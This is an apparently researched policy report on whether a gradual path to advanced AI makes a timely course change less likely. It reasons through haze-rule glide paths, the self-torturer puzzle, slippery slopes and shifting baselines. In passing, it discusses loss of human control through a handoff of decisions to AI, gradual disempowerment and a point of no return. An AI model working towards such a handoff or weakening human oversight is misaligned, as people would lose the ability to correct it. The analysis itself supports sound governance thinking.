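# Glide Paths to Advanced AI: How Gradual Progress Affects the Chance of Changing Course in Time

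## What a glide path is and why it matters for advanced AI

A glide path is the line that an aircraft follows down to the runway. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase means a smooth course towards advanced AI in which each stage differs little from the one before. People disagree about whether such a course is good. Some think a gradual transition makes it less likely that people will notice a danger, agree about it and act before important commitments become irreversible. Others think small steps are what allow people to see and correct mistakes.

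In aviation, a glide path usually slopes down at about three degrees, so the aircraft loses a little over 300 feet per nautical mile. A radio beam, or a row of red and white lights beside the runway, shows the pilot whether the aircraft is too high or too low. The descent changes little from one second to the next until the wheels touch, but the pilot knows where the path ends, can tell when the aircraft has left it, and can break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). People who use the term as a metaphor in other fields can easily leave out all three of these features.

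### Two planned descents

The US Regional Haze Rule keeps the first two. Its aim is to rid 156 national parks and wilderness areas of haze from human pollution. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; West Virginia; Regional Haze State Implementation Plan* (2025), a decision of the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out the method. Officials take the measured haze on the most impaired fifth of days in 2000–2004, estimate what those days would look like in 2064 under natural conditions, and draw a straight line between the two. The unit is the deciview, a haze index on which higher numbers mean murkier air. If *B* is the starting value and *N* the natural one, the line in year *t* stands at

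*B* − (*B* − *N*) × (*t* − 2004) / 60.

An imaginary park that starts at 12 deciviews of haze and has a natural level of 6 should therefore improve by 0.1 deciviews a year and reach 9.6 by 2028. The official name for this slope is the "uniform rate of progress", and planners also call the line a glidepath. The Western Regional Air Partnership (2021) helped build an air-pollution model partly so that western states could compare their projected 2028 haze with the glidepath.

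The consequences of falling behind the line are mild, and a state may only have to explain itself. The rule, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a state that plans slower progress to show that no further pollution controls would be reasonable and to publish how many years it would take to reach natural visibility at the slower rate. Nobody can enforce the progress goals directly, and EPA's *Air Plan Approvals; Illinois; Regional Haze Plan for the Second Implementation Period* (2026) describes the line as a "tracking metric".

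In 2025 the EPA changed how it treats states that are below the line. In 2017 it had refused to treat the line as a "safe harbor" for states whose air was improving fast enough, because the law requires states to look for further progress in every planning period. In January 2025 it proposed to reject West Virginia's plan, but by July, according to the agency, it had approved the same plan under a new policy. Under that policy, the EPA presumes that progress is reasonable if a park is below the line and the state has considered four factors, including the cost of controls and the time they take.

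The agency denies that this is a safe harbor because it still reviews each plan, and it notes that Congress asked for reasonable progress, not the maximum. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Sought Comment on Possible Changes to Regional Haze Rule* (2025) interprets the policy less favorably, as requiring a state to consider the four factors but not to let the analysis shape its plan. Opponents have challenged the West Virginia approval in a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *EPA Asks 4th Circ. To Back 'Streamlined' Haze Plan Reviews*.

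Visibility has still improved under the programme. EPA's *Visibility Protection* (2025), a notice of plans to rewrite the rule, puts the average regional improvement between 2000 and 2019 at 0.5% to 2.5% a year. It is hard to tell how much of that the line itself caused. Officials drew the line to expose states that were behind schedule, but it is now also used as a reason to ask less of states that are ahead.

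US telephone companies had long charged one another for completing calls. In 2011 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), decided to phase out these charges and used the phrase "glide path" for the timetable. The FCC's *Connect America Fund; A National Broadband Plan for Our Future* (2011) describes "measured but firm glide paths" that would give the industry certainty and time to adapt. *Intercarrier Compensation Reforms* (2011), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the later steps. One group of charges was to fall by thirds each July from 2014, reaching $0.0007 a minute in 2016 and zero in 2017. A related charge, for carrying the call part of the way, would generally reach zero in 2018. Smaller companies had more time to make the changes.

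The steps on this path happen on set dates, so none of them depends on a measurement. The commission made one hard decision in 2011, and each July's cut followed from it without a new debate about whether the charges should exist.

### A path that nobody drew

In both of these cases, somebody chose the destination first and then filled in the steps. AI development mostly works the other way round. A company releases a system and then a somewhat better one, other firms and governments find uses for each, and the end state is whatever the steps add up to. The phrase "glide path" is borrowed from other fields, has no agreed founding text in AI, and covers both planned and unplanned courses. The difference matters a good deal because an unplanned path has no intended course against which anyone could measure a departure.

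Researchers constantly plot AI's progress and extend the curve, but these curves are not glide paths because they are fitted to existing results. When a new system lands above the curve, we can conclude only that the forecast was too low. In a national park, by contrast, haze above the line means the park is behind on something a government undertook to do.

Four terms help describe how a planned path differs from an unplanned one. The *baseline* is the past state with which people compare the present. The haze rule has a fixed baseline, 2000–2004, so sixty years of small changes will show up as one large change. A rolling baseline moves forward with time, as when someone compares this year's AI only with last year's, so the total change never shows up. A *threshold* is a level that calls for a different action, whether or not anything visible happens there. A *trigger* is the measured value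 at which people have agreed to start responding. It is usually below the threshold because responses take time. The *lead time* is the delay between deciding on a response and the response taking effect. The haze rule accounts for lead time by forbidding states to dismiss a pollution control as unnecessary merely because nobody could install it before the current planning period ends.

Thresholds for a technology go out of date as it improves. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s by setting a limit on their speed. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the limit six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

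In this report, a *course change* is a deliberate decision to slow, stop, reverse or redirect a trajectory. Fixing a fault in one model and carrying on is an adjustment, not a course change. Course changes often follow a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger to many people at once. The report is concerned with the trajectory of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. That trajectory may include a *handoff*, the transfer of decisions, or of the ability to overrule them, from people to AI systems.

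The *point of no return* is the last moment at which those who would want to change course still could. After it, the change is practically irreversible, a notion that comes from *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022). The paper defines an irreversible change as one that lasts, that people can undo only with enormous effort, if at all, and that creates, ruins or damages something irreplaceable. It adds "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred.

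Their two examples fail that test in different ways. Electricity is practically irreversible because people depend on it, and removing it now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons are practically irreversible because they changed the incentives of great powers, and dismantling the warheads would not remove the knowledge of how to build them. Irreversibility is not bad in itself, since few people regret electricity, but it becomes bad when the people bound by a commitment would have refused it on reflection. The definition also applies only to changes that have already happened, so a point of no return is much easier to recognise after it has been passed.

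### Gradual does not mean slow

"Gradual" describes the size of the steps, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about speed, which causes much confusion.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, offers a measure that distinguishes the two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks.) The group calls an advance discontinuous when it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. For example, one series of ratings for chess programs had a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology. The group had verified around five, though its search was unfinished.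 It excludes cases in which a quantity goes from zero to one, because even trivial cases, such as the first scooter of a new brand, would count as infinite jumps.

Because discontinuities are measured against past progress, a technology can move extremely fast without having any. Suppose that some ability doubles in twelve months, and that each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. Each doubling looks much like the last, but the twentieth takes only about seven weeks, and by then, less than nine years from the start, the ability has grown a millionfold. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI would likewise not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might not notice the distinction. The group doubted that this would happen, because feedback loops are common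 and very rarely come to dominate events.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what people measure. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that some common tests make steadily improving skills appear to emerge suddenly. For example, if a task has ten steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds on 35% of attempts, and at 99% on 90% of them. Someone who measures only finished tasks would see the system go from useless to dependable, even though its accuracy on each step rose gradually.

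By December 2026, the strongest public AI systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams with little supervision. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The methods for controlling and monitoring it remain imperfect.

Nobody knows what path AI progress will take from here. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* lists three possible routes from AGI to AI that far exceeds human ability: more of the same steady progress, a rapid rise as AI speeds up its own development, or a much longer route with technical and practical obstacles. The argument about glide paths applies most directly to the first, and to the second if the rise is continuous.

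### The argument and its rival

Set out in steps, the case for worrying about a gradual path runs as follows.

1. Each step on the path is close to the one before.
2. A course change happens only when people see that some step, or some state they have reached, calls for it.
3. Small steps make the need for a course change harder to see, to agree on or to act on.
4. Meanwhile changing course costs more and more, until it is impossible.
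5. So a gradual path is likelier than an abrupt one to pass the point of no return without a course change.

The first premise is the least controversial, at least for the spread of software. AI Impacts observes that a new audio player may be easy to copy, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. If AI systems arrive in the same way, each adoption is a modest upgrade, and nobody faces a choice between the world before AI and the world after it.

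Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* offers some support for the second and fourth premises. It warns that if governments start to build their capacity to act only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The fourth premise also closely resembles the idea of gradual disempowerment, a piecemeal loss of human influence to AI systems. But delay and rising costs can also keep people from changing course in time on an abrupt path, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late whether progress is gradual or abrupt.

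The comparison therefore depends on the third premise, which has to show that small steps, and not just human slowness, keep people from acting. The second premise also gives critics a way to resist the conclusion, because people can respond to a *state* without being alarmed by any *step*. Under the haze rule, for example, no single day's air is shocking, but officials can use a fixed baseline and a published line to see when a park is behind.

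An abrupt path is not necessarily safer either. A sudden jump could act as a warning shot, frightening people while they can still respond, but some jumps would leave them unable to respond. AI Impacts associates large discontinuities with one party gaining a decisive advantage, or with a single deployment on which a great deal depends. In those cases, the step that alarms people could also be the point of no return.

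The rival claim is that small steps give people more time, and more evidence from systems that are not yet dangerous. AI companies appeal to this claim when they defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of improving systems so that society can adapt to each. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* makes the related point that regulation can develop gradually, and society can adapt, more easily when advanced AI is further off. But that benefit comes from having more years, which small steps do not guarantee.

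One inequality is enough to show where the two sides part. Let *R* be the time people take to recognise a problem and agree on a response, *L* the lead time, and *T* the time until the point of no return, all in years from the same starting date. A course change comes in time only if

*R* + *L* < *T*.

Suppose that on an abrupt path, an alarming event brings agreement after four years and the response takes another three. The response takes effect in year seven, a year before the point of no return in year eight. Now suppose that a gradual path moves the point of no return to year ten, but agreement takes until year eight because no single event alarms people. The response then takes effect in year eleven, a year too late. The rival claim is that a steady supply of evidence would bring agreement sooner than this. If agreement took six years on the gradual path, the response would take effect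 in year nine, which would be in time only because of the two extra years.

A path that is gradual and fast poses a problem for both sides. Acceleration shortens *T*, but passing a law takes as long as before. People on such a path could face small steps, with whatever effect those have on their judgement, without getting the extra time on which the rival claim depends.

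## Why no single step seems worth refusing

The third premise in the case against gradual paths is that small steps make it harder to change course. This would have some force even if people noticed every step. Philosophers have described choices in which a careful person knows exactly where a path leads and still seems to have good reason to take each step.

### From heaps to decisions

The simplest model is the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand form a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But anyone who applies that rule 9,995 times must falsely conclude that five grains form a heap.

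Philosophers call the rule that one grain never matters a tolerance principle. Elson explains in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that most people who study vagueness agree such principles are false as universal rules. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, though nobody knows it and perhaps nobody can. Others think the number is indeterminate, perhaps because people have never used the word "heap" precisely enough to fix one. On both views, the rule fails somewhere in the middle range, but nobody can identify the grain at which it fails.

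Elson uses the term "practical sorites" for a harder version of the sand puzzle, in which someone has to act and so cannot decline to answer, as they could in an argument. He borrows an example from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before dark. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and no cairn, so at every moment he may as well rest a little longer, and he never begins. Elson compares this with an exact version, in which a cairn takes fifteen stones, each stone takes half an hour and nightfall is ten hours away. There, the shepherd can rest for two and a half hours and must then start. In the original case he also has to start at some point, but he cannot say exactly when.

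### The self-torturer

The American philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem involving one person's preferences in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, first published in 1990. A person agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that she cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week, she can try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was. She then either stays at that setting or receives $10,000 to advance by one. Outside these trials, she can never turn the dial back.

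Getting $10,000 for a change she can't feel is a good deal, and it looks just as good the next week. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

Four assumptions generate the trap.

1. Each advance, considered alone, is worth taking, because the extra pain is nil or trifling and the money is not.
2. The last setting, with all the money, is worse than the first setting with none.
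3. The wearer cannot go back.
4. She decides each week by comparing only the current setting with the next.

The first two make her preferences run in a circle. She prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard rational choice theory rules out such circles, since it requires that someone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. The circle is harmful because she can't turn the dial back. If she could, she could go too far, feel the result and return to a comfortable setting.

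The problem arises even though she knows what the pain is like. In any week she can turn the dial to 1,000 to feel what is coming, or to 0 to remember life without pain. Even with such a clear, fixed baseline, she learns only how far the dial has moved, not which advance to refuse.

### Whether every step can be harmless

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy disputed the first assumption in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997). Suppose the wearer spends her trial period recording how each setting feels, many times and in different orders. Her records for 0 and 1,000 will differ greatly, so the records for at least two neighbouring settings must differ too. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, and someone who cares about pain should take that into account.

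In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore make the same point with a meter that reads only in whole kilovolts. However gradually someone raises the voltage, the display must jump from 0 to 1 at some step. They also explain how neighbouring settings could seem identical when compared directly, even if they really differ. The pain at a setting may depend on what the wearer felt just before, so she might describe 750 and 751 in the same way when she switches between them, but differently when she reaches each from 0.

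This refutes the claim that no step ever hurts, if the wearer cares about her pain over time and not only about what she can feel at the moment of choosing. But the trap does not depend on the steps being painless. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that a large payment could outweigh a slight pain that the wearer does feel.

Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this version to a common shortcut. When two options are close on one feature and far apart on another, people ignore the feature on which they are close. Suppose applicants A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer who treats a one-point gap as no gap will prefer A to B, and B to C, because the first has more experience in each case. But if the employer cares most about intelligence when the gap is noticeable, the two-point gap between A and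 C will make the employer prefer C to A. In experiments, the psychologist Amos Tversky got people to form circular preferences like these. When he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's remedy is for the wearer to compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour, by asking what sum of money would make staying at 0 just as good. For setting 11, with its $110,000 and faint discomfort, the answer might be $60,000. For setting 749, with its $7.49 million and great pain, she might be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0. Each setting then has a monetary value, so her preferences among them cannot form a cycle.

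If every setting has a value, one of them (or a few in a tie) must be the best. In a model that Elson uses for illustration, each advance brings 5 units of benefit from money, while the total harm from pain grows by about a third per setting. The net benefit at setting *n* is roughly

5*n* − 1.333<sup>*n*</sup>,

which peaks at setting 10, at a little over 32 units. Stopping at 9 or 11 would lose less than one unit, so near the peak the exact place hardly matters. Further on it matters a great deal. The single advance from 15 to 16 loses roughly 20 units and leaves the wearer worse off than when she started. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, notes that economists reason about pollution in the same way. Some pollution is worth tolerating for the benefits that come with it, up to the point at which one more unit would do more harm than good.

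This reply has an awkward consequence for isolated choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain undetectably worse. Surely he may accept. But his pain could be exactly what the self-torturer would feel at her best stopping point, and if one more advance would be a mistake for her, it is hard to see why the injection would not be a mistake for Barry. This is a difficulty for the theory, but a smaller one for AI policy, because a release or deployment is almost never the last of its kind.

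Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of smoking is more troubling. Suppose each cigarette has the same tiny, independent chance of starting a cancer. Damage does not build up, so the trade-off is the same for every cigarette and there is no best point at which to quit. At a chance of 1 in 100,000 per cigarette, someone who smoked a pack a day for 27 years would still have about an 86% chance of cancer. If the pleasure is worth the risk once, it is worth it every time, so standard theory permits only smoking always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that implausible, since a sensible person could surely smoke a few cigarettes and quit. A series of AI releases, each with a small independent chance of disaster, would have the same structure, and nobody could work out when to stop by measuring the risk of each release, however accurately.

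### Judging the series instead of the step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is to judge the whole series of choices. They argue that most human projects are vague. Writing a book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is essential. Stopping to read one more newspaper article never prevents the writer from finishing, though doing so every time does. The writer must therefore work enough overall, but at most moments is free to work or not. A pattern of behaviour can be irrational even if no single act within it is. The self-torturer has two vague projects, a life fairly free of pain and a decent sum of money, and she is rational if she stops at any point that achieves both.

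The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have such goals. It treats the wish to avoid pain as a matter of degree, not a wish to stay below some blurry limit. Elson argues that the puzzle is just a sorites. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied this because the wearer is weighing pain against money, not looking for the edge of "bearable". Elson replies that "worth another $10,000" has a blurry edge too, so the belief that one more advance is always worth it is another tolerance principle, and it is false somewhere on the dial. The wearer should then pick a setting in the blurry zone, since any setting outside it is definitely not the best.

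In practice, both accounts have much the same implication for the wearer, who should advance for a while and stop somewhere in the middle. But Tenenbaum and Raffman's version is harder to apply to a group. If no single step is a mistake, no official who approves one is at fault, and nobody in particular is responsible for stopping. Individuals stop by habit. In one of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, someone takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web and stops browsing in time to finish the memo. Governments and industries have no such habit, so they usually need a rule.

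### Picking a place to stop

The obvious rule is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a wearer who planned to stop at 25 and now wants to go on should keep to her plan, because if she went on, she would probably slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Duncan MacIntosh suggests choosing the stopping point at random within a range that is clearly safe.

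Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 is richer and feels no worse, so she has hardly been irrational. She also need not expect to slide to the end, since a rational person can stop at 26. This seems right for one perfectly rational person but is less reassuring for a committee. Whatever argument persuaded the committee to move its limit from 25 to 26 will be just as good at 26, and outsiders will have little reason to believe it will keep to the new limit.

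The Canadian philosopher Chrisoula Andreou proposes a less precise standard. According to Budolfson, in *Choosing Well* (2023) she has the wearer sort the settings into broad categories, from fantastic down to terrible. To be rational, the wearer must end up in the best category available, even though she will always prefer some other setting to the one she chose.

Budolfson doubts that anyone could find that category at the start. The wearer cannot learn from a week of trying the settings what it would be like to live for years with so much pain and money. He advises her to keep advancing until she can tell that she has passed the best point, and then stop.

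That advice is sensible for Quinn's dial, where a small overshoot does little harm and stopping takes effect at once. Budolfson compares it to a game in which each successful day pays $10,000 and going a day too far costs $100. The advice is dangerous if overshooting does serious harm or stopping is slow. In Elson's model, a wearer who notices at setting 12 that things are getting worse has lost less than four units. But if the dial took four more settings to stop, she would end at 16 and wish she had never started. Learning along the way is enough only if people can detect the harm at least one lead time before it becomes unacceptable.

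### Climate change, the nearest policy case

Andreou argues that environmental damage does not require the conflict of interest often used to explain it, in which each polluter gains and leaves most of the harm to others. If each act has a negligible effect, even a single person or a united group could ruin its surroundings by following understandable but circular preferences. So an agreement that ended all rivalry would not be enough by itself, because the group would still have to decide which of its own steps to refuse.

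Elson's article *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026) applies the idea to global warming. One drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car does no meaningful harm. Handing the problem to governments doesn't remove it, because one medium-sized country that slightly reduced its flights would also barely affect the climate, and some of its people could lose their jobs. Governments therefore face the same temptation to turn the dial once more with each policy.

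Elson proposes setting a target and keeping to it, even though the exact number is partly arbitrary. In a version of the puzzle that pays £10,000 a turn, he would stop at £50,000, and he thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He makes a similar point about the 2°C limit on warming. Scientific reasons may support a figure near that, but they are too imprecise to rule out one slightly higher or lower. Warming of 2.1°C may well be only slightly worse, but that is a poor reason to move the target, since the same would then be true of 2.2°C. Elson concedes that agreeing on a goal is easier than keeping to it once the sacrifices begin.

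### How one step can change the next decision

Quinn's wearer faces the same offer every week, and accepting it leaves her preferences unchanged. In politics, one decision often changes the next. The American law professor Volokh (2003) analysed how this happens in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He later serialised the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, and one instalment, *Slippery Slope June*, opens with the claim that gun registration might lead to gun confiscation.

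One step can lead to another by making it easier or cheaper to carry out. With a gun register, for example, officials who wanted to confiscate guns would already know where many of them were. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* therefore advises legislators and voters to consider how a measure would change the difficulty and expense of later ones. A compromise can also collapse because it is too hard or expensive to administer. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. A rule that a person must check every risky decision by an AI system could fail in the same way if checking proved slow and expensive.

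A law can also change attitudes, because people may infer from its existence that the reasons for it are sound and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Some campaigners count on this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban. He called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and wrote that its real use was to get the public used to regulation.

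A step can also shift political power. If registration discouraged people from owning guns, fewer voters would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. Similarly, a company that grows rich from one use of AI has more money to lobby for the next.

These claims are about cause and effect, so they need evidence, unlike the puzzle of the self-torturer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives a suggestive case. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said a measure about minors' access to cigarette machines was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. This sequence does not prove that the first measure helped bring about the second, because opinion about smoking may have been changing anyway, and the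 commission might have passed the ban without the earlier measure.

The logical problem can arise even if earlier steps don't influence later ones, and a causal slope can exist even if every step is large and obvious. They need different remedies because a fixed line solves the logical problem, but a causal slope can undermine that line by making it harder to keep or changing who has the power to defend it. The two can also reinforce each other. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, and once people accept a justification for one step, it is available for the next.

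Causal slopes can also lead towards more regulation. If developers had to report their largest training runs, the government would have the list it needed to cap them later. This gives some people a reason to support a modest reporting rule and others a reason to fight it.

### One line for many people

A limit on AI, such as a capability threshold that a company sets for itself, can be reasonable even though its exact place is arbitrary. Someone could object to any limit that a system just over the line is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but Quinn's puzzle shows why this objection is weak. It would count equally against a line anywhere else, so anyone who accepted it every time would never stop.

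Whether a line is needed at all depends on where the path ends. Quinn stipulates that the last setting is agony, and the wearer can confirm this by trying it, but nobody can try out the end of the path to advanced AI. People who expect it to be good reject the second assumption, and if they are right there is no trap, however small the steps. Reasoning about small steps cannot settle whether they are right.

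The wearer is also the only person who can turn her dial, but in AI several companies and governments can turn the same dial, and each receives a payment for its own turns. Suppose that four developers choose stopping points between 40 and 60 and a fifth, who is more optimistic, chooses 90. The dial still goes to 90, so the other four have given up payments without preventing anything, and each has a reason to start turning it again.

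Some philosophers reply that each party should still do its part, because the outcome gets worse at some threshold number of participants and any one of them might be the one who reaches it. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that some collective problems have no such threshold. Developers therefore cannot always rely on the threshold argument to keep them cooperating, so they need to agree on one limit and have some assurance that the others will keep to it.

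An arbitrary choice of limit does no harm when one person makes it, but it becomes an obstacle when a group has to agree. Nobody can show that 50 is better than 55, so a party that would profit from 55 can hold out for it in good faith. Conspicuous numbers, such as round ones, help because each party can more easily guess that the others will settle on them too, even though they are no more accurate than the numbers near them. Elson observes that people aim for eight hours of sleep, not seven hours and 55 minutes, and that 2°C has a similar appeal.

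## When steady change goes unnoticed

The wearer in Quinn's puzzle always knows how far her dial has moved, because in any trial week she can turn it to 0 and feel the difference. People living through a real trend can rarely compare the present with the past so directly, so they may fail to respond to a gradual change simply because they do not notice it. Part of this problem is statistical, and for that part the common intuition that slow change is harder to catch in time is half wrong.

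### How long a trend takes to show

Scientists who monitor the atmosphere meet the problem in a simple form. The ozone over a measuring station may be changing by a fraction of a percent a year while the monthly readings jump about by several percent. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for *n*, the number of years of monthly readings it takes to tell such a trend from the noise:

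*n* = [ (3.3 *s* / *w*) × √((1 + *f*) / (1 − *f*)) ]<sup>2/3</sup>

Here *w* is the trend per year and *s* is the noise, the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend (roughly, how far a typical month is from the trend). The autocorrelation, *f*, is how strongly one unusual month tends to follow another. It is 0 if each month is independent of the last and approaches 1 if unusual spells last a long time.

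The formula comes from how precisely a slope can be estimated. If the months are independent, the typical error in the estimated yearly trend is about *s*/*n*<sup>3/2</sup>. This error shrinks quickly because a longer record contains more readings and covers more time. By convention, a trend counts as real if the estimate is at least twice its typical error. A trend exactly twice the error would pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true trend as above it. For a 90% chance of passing, the trend must be about 3.3 times the error, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

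With *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, a trend of 0.1 a year takes about 10.3 years to detect, by which time the total drift is about 1.0 *s*. A trend of 0.05 a year takes about 16.3 years, by which time the drift is about 0.8 *s*. Halving the speed multiplies the detection time by about 1.6 rather than 2, so observers detect the slower drift later but after less total change.

For a course change, the time left after detection matters more than the date of detection. Suppose serious harm begins once the drift reaches 2 *s*. At 0.1 *s* a year, harm begins in year 20, nearly ten years after detection. At 0.05 *s* a year, it begins in year 40, almost 24 years after detection. A faster trend of 0.2 *s* a year is detected after 6.5 years, but harm begins in year 10, which leaves only 3.5 years. An observer with a complete record therefore has good reason to prefer the slow path.

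A sudden jump is easier to date than a steady drift, but no easier to catch early. If the level rose by 1 *s* overnight, an observer who knew the old level well would need about eleven monthly readings to meet the same standard of proof. By then the whole change would have happened, and it would be about as large as the total change from the drift of 0.1 a year when that is detected.

Trends take longer to detect in real records. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the wait for the faster of the two original trends rises from 10.3 years to 14.7, and for the slower one from 16.3 to 23.4. The autocorrelation is also hard to know in advance. Weatherhead and colleagues put the wait at about 14 years for ozone at Tateno in Japan, but with only two years of data for estimating the autocorrelation, the plausible range was 9 to 20 years. A new instrument or a moved station can lengthen the wait by 50%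 or more, because a jump in the readings could come from the equipment or from the air. All of these problems delay detection, but none of them makes slow drift uniquely dangerous.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

The calculation assumes that the observer keeps the whole record and fits a line through it. Suppose she instead compares each month only with the average of the previous five years. That average describes conditions about two and a half years ago, so with a drift of 0.1 *s* a year, the gap between the current month and that average is about 0.25 *s*. The gap stays the same size in year 50, when the total drift is 5 *s*.

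| Drift per year | Years to detect it from the full record | Total drift by then | Gap from a rolling five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 *s* | 6.5 | 1.3 *s* | 0.5 *s* |
| 0.1 *s* | 10.3 | 1.0 *s* | 0.25 *s* |
| 0.05 *s* | 16.3 | 0.8 *s* | 0.13 *s* |
| 0.025 *s* | 25.9 | 0.65 *s* | 0.06 *s* |

A gap that small never grows enough to raise a clear alarm. If a warning went off whenever a month was 2 *s* above the baseline, noise alone would trigger it in a little over 2% of months. With a drift of 0.1 a year and a rolling baseline, it would go off in about 4% of months, and people would have no reason to treat these warnings differently from the false ones. If the baseline had stayed at the starting level, the warning would go off in half of all months by year 20.

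If the same 2 *s* came in one jump, the gap from the rolling average would start at 2 *s* and shrink to zero over the next five years as the average caught up. The present would look strange to people for a few years, while a gradual change of the same total size never makes it look strange.

This is the strongest form of the claim that small steps hide a trend, and it depends entirely on the baseline moving. An observer could defeat it fairly easily by writing down the gap each year. Most of the gaps would be positive, and before long she could infer the trend from them. But her list of old gaps would itself be a fixed record, and she would have to think of keeping it.

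### Whether human baselines move

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave the idea its usual name in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks, so the profession loses track of the total decline. In one of the essay's examples, a colleague's grandfather in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

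As the title indicates, this was a collection of anecdotes, and Pauly did not test the idea. The mechanism also depends on people who remember earlier conditions retiring, so the baseline can move without anyone forgetting. That could matter a great deal on a path that lasts sixty years, but it fits AI poorly because the same researchers, officials and executives have watched most of the recent progress. A moving baseline would therefore have to operate within a single person's memory.

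Better evidence for that comes from the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues (2019) compared more than two billion social media posts from the United States with temperatures by week and county to see when people remark on the temperature. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others in recent years, and the same unusual temperature drew less comment where people had recently experienced it more often. People adjusted quickly, and their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, which makes the five-year average in the example above a fair guess.

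Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, and no longer minded. Using software that rates the mood of a text, they found that the unusual temperatures kept making posts more negative even after people had stopped mentioning them. They also combined their estimate of the moving baseline with climate projections. In these projections, temperatures rise a great deal over this century, but the anomalies stay small and hard to distinguish from zero when measured against what people would by then regard as normal.

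This is good evidence that a baseline can move within a few years, but the baseline is for what people find worth mentioning. Someone who no longer posts about a warm February may still know from the news that the climate is warming. The people in the study also weren't trying to detect any change, unlike the scientist with an ozone record.

Moore and colleagues call the pattern a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog will jump out of hot water but sit in slowly heated water until it dies. A healthy frog becomes restless and tries to get out as the water warms, and one dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly hurt to jump. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed in slowly heated water only if he had removed their brains.

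### Seeing the whole record

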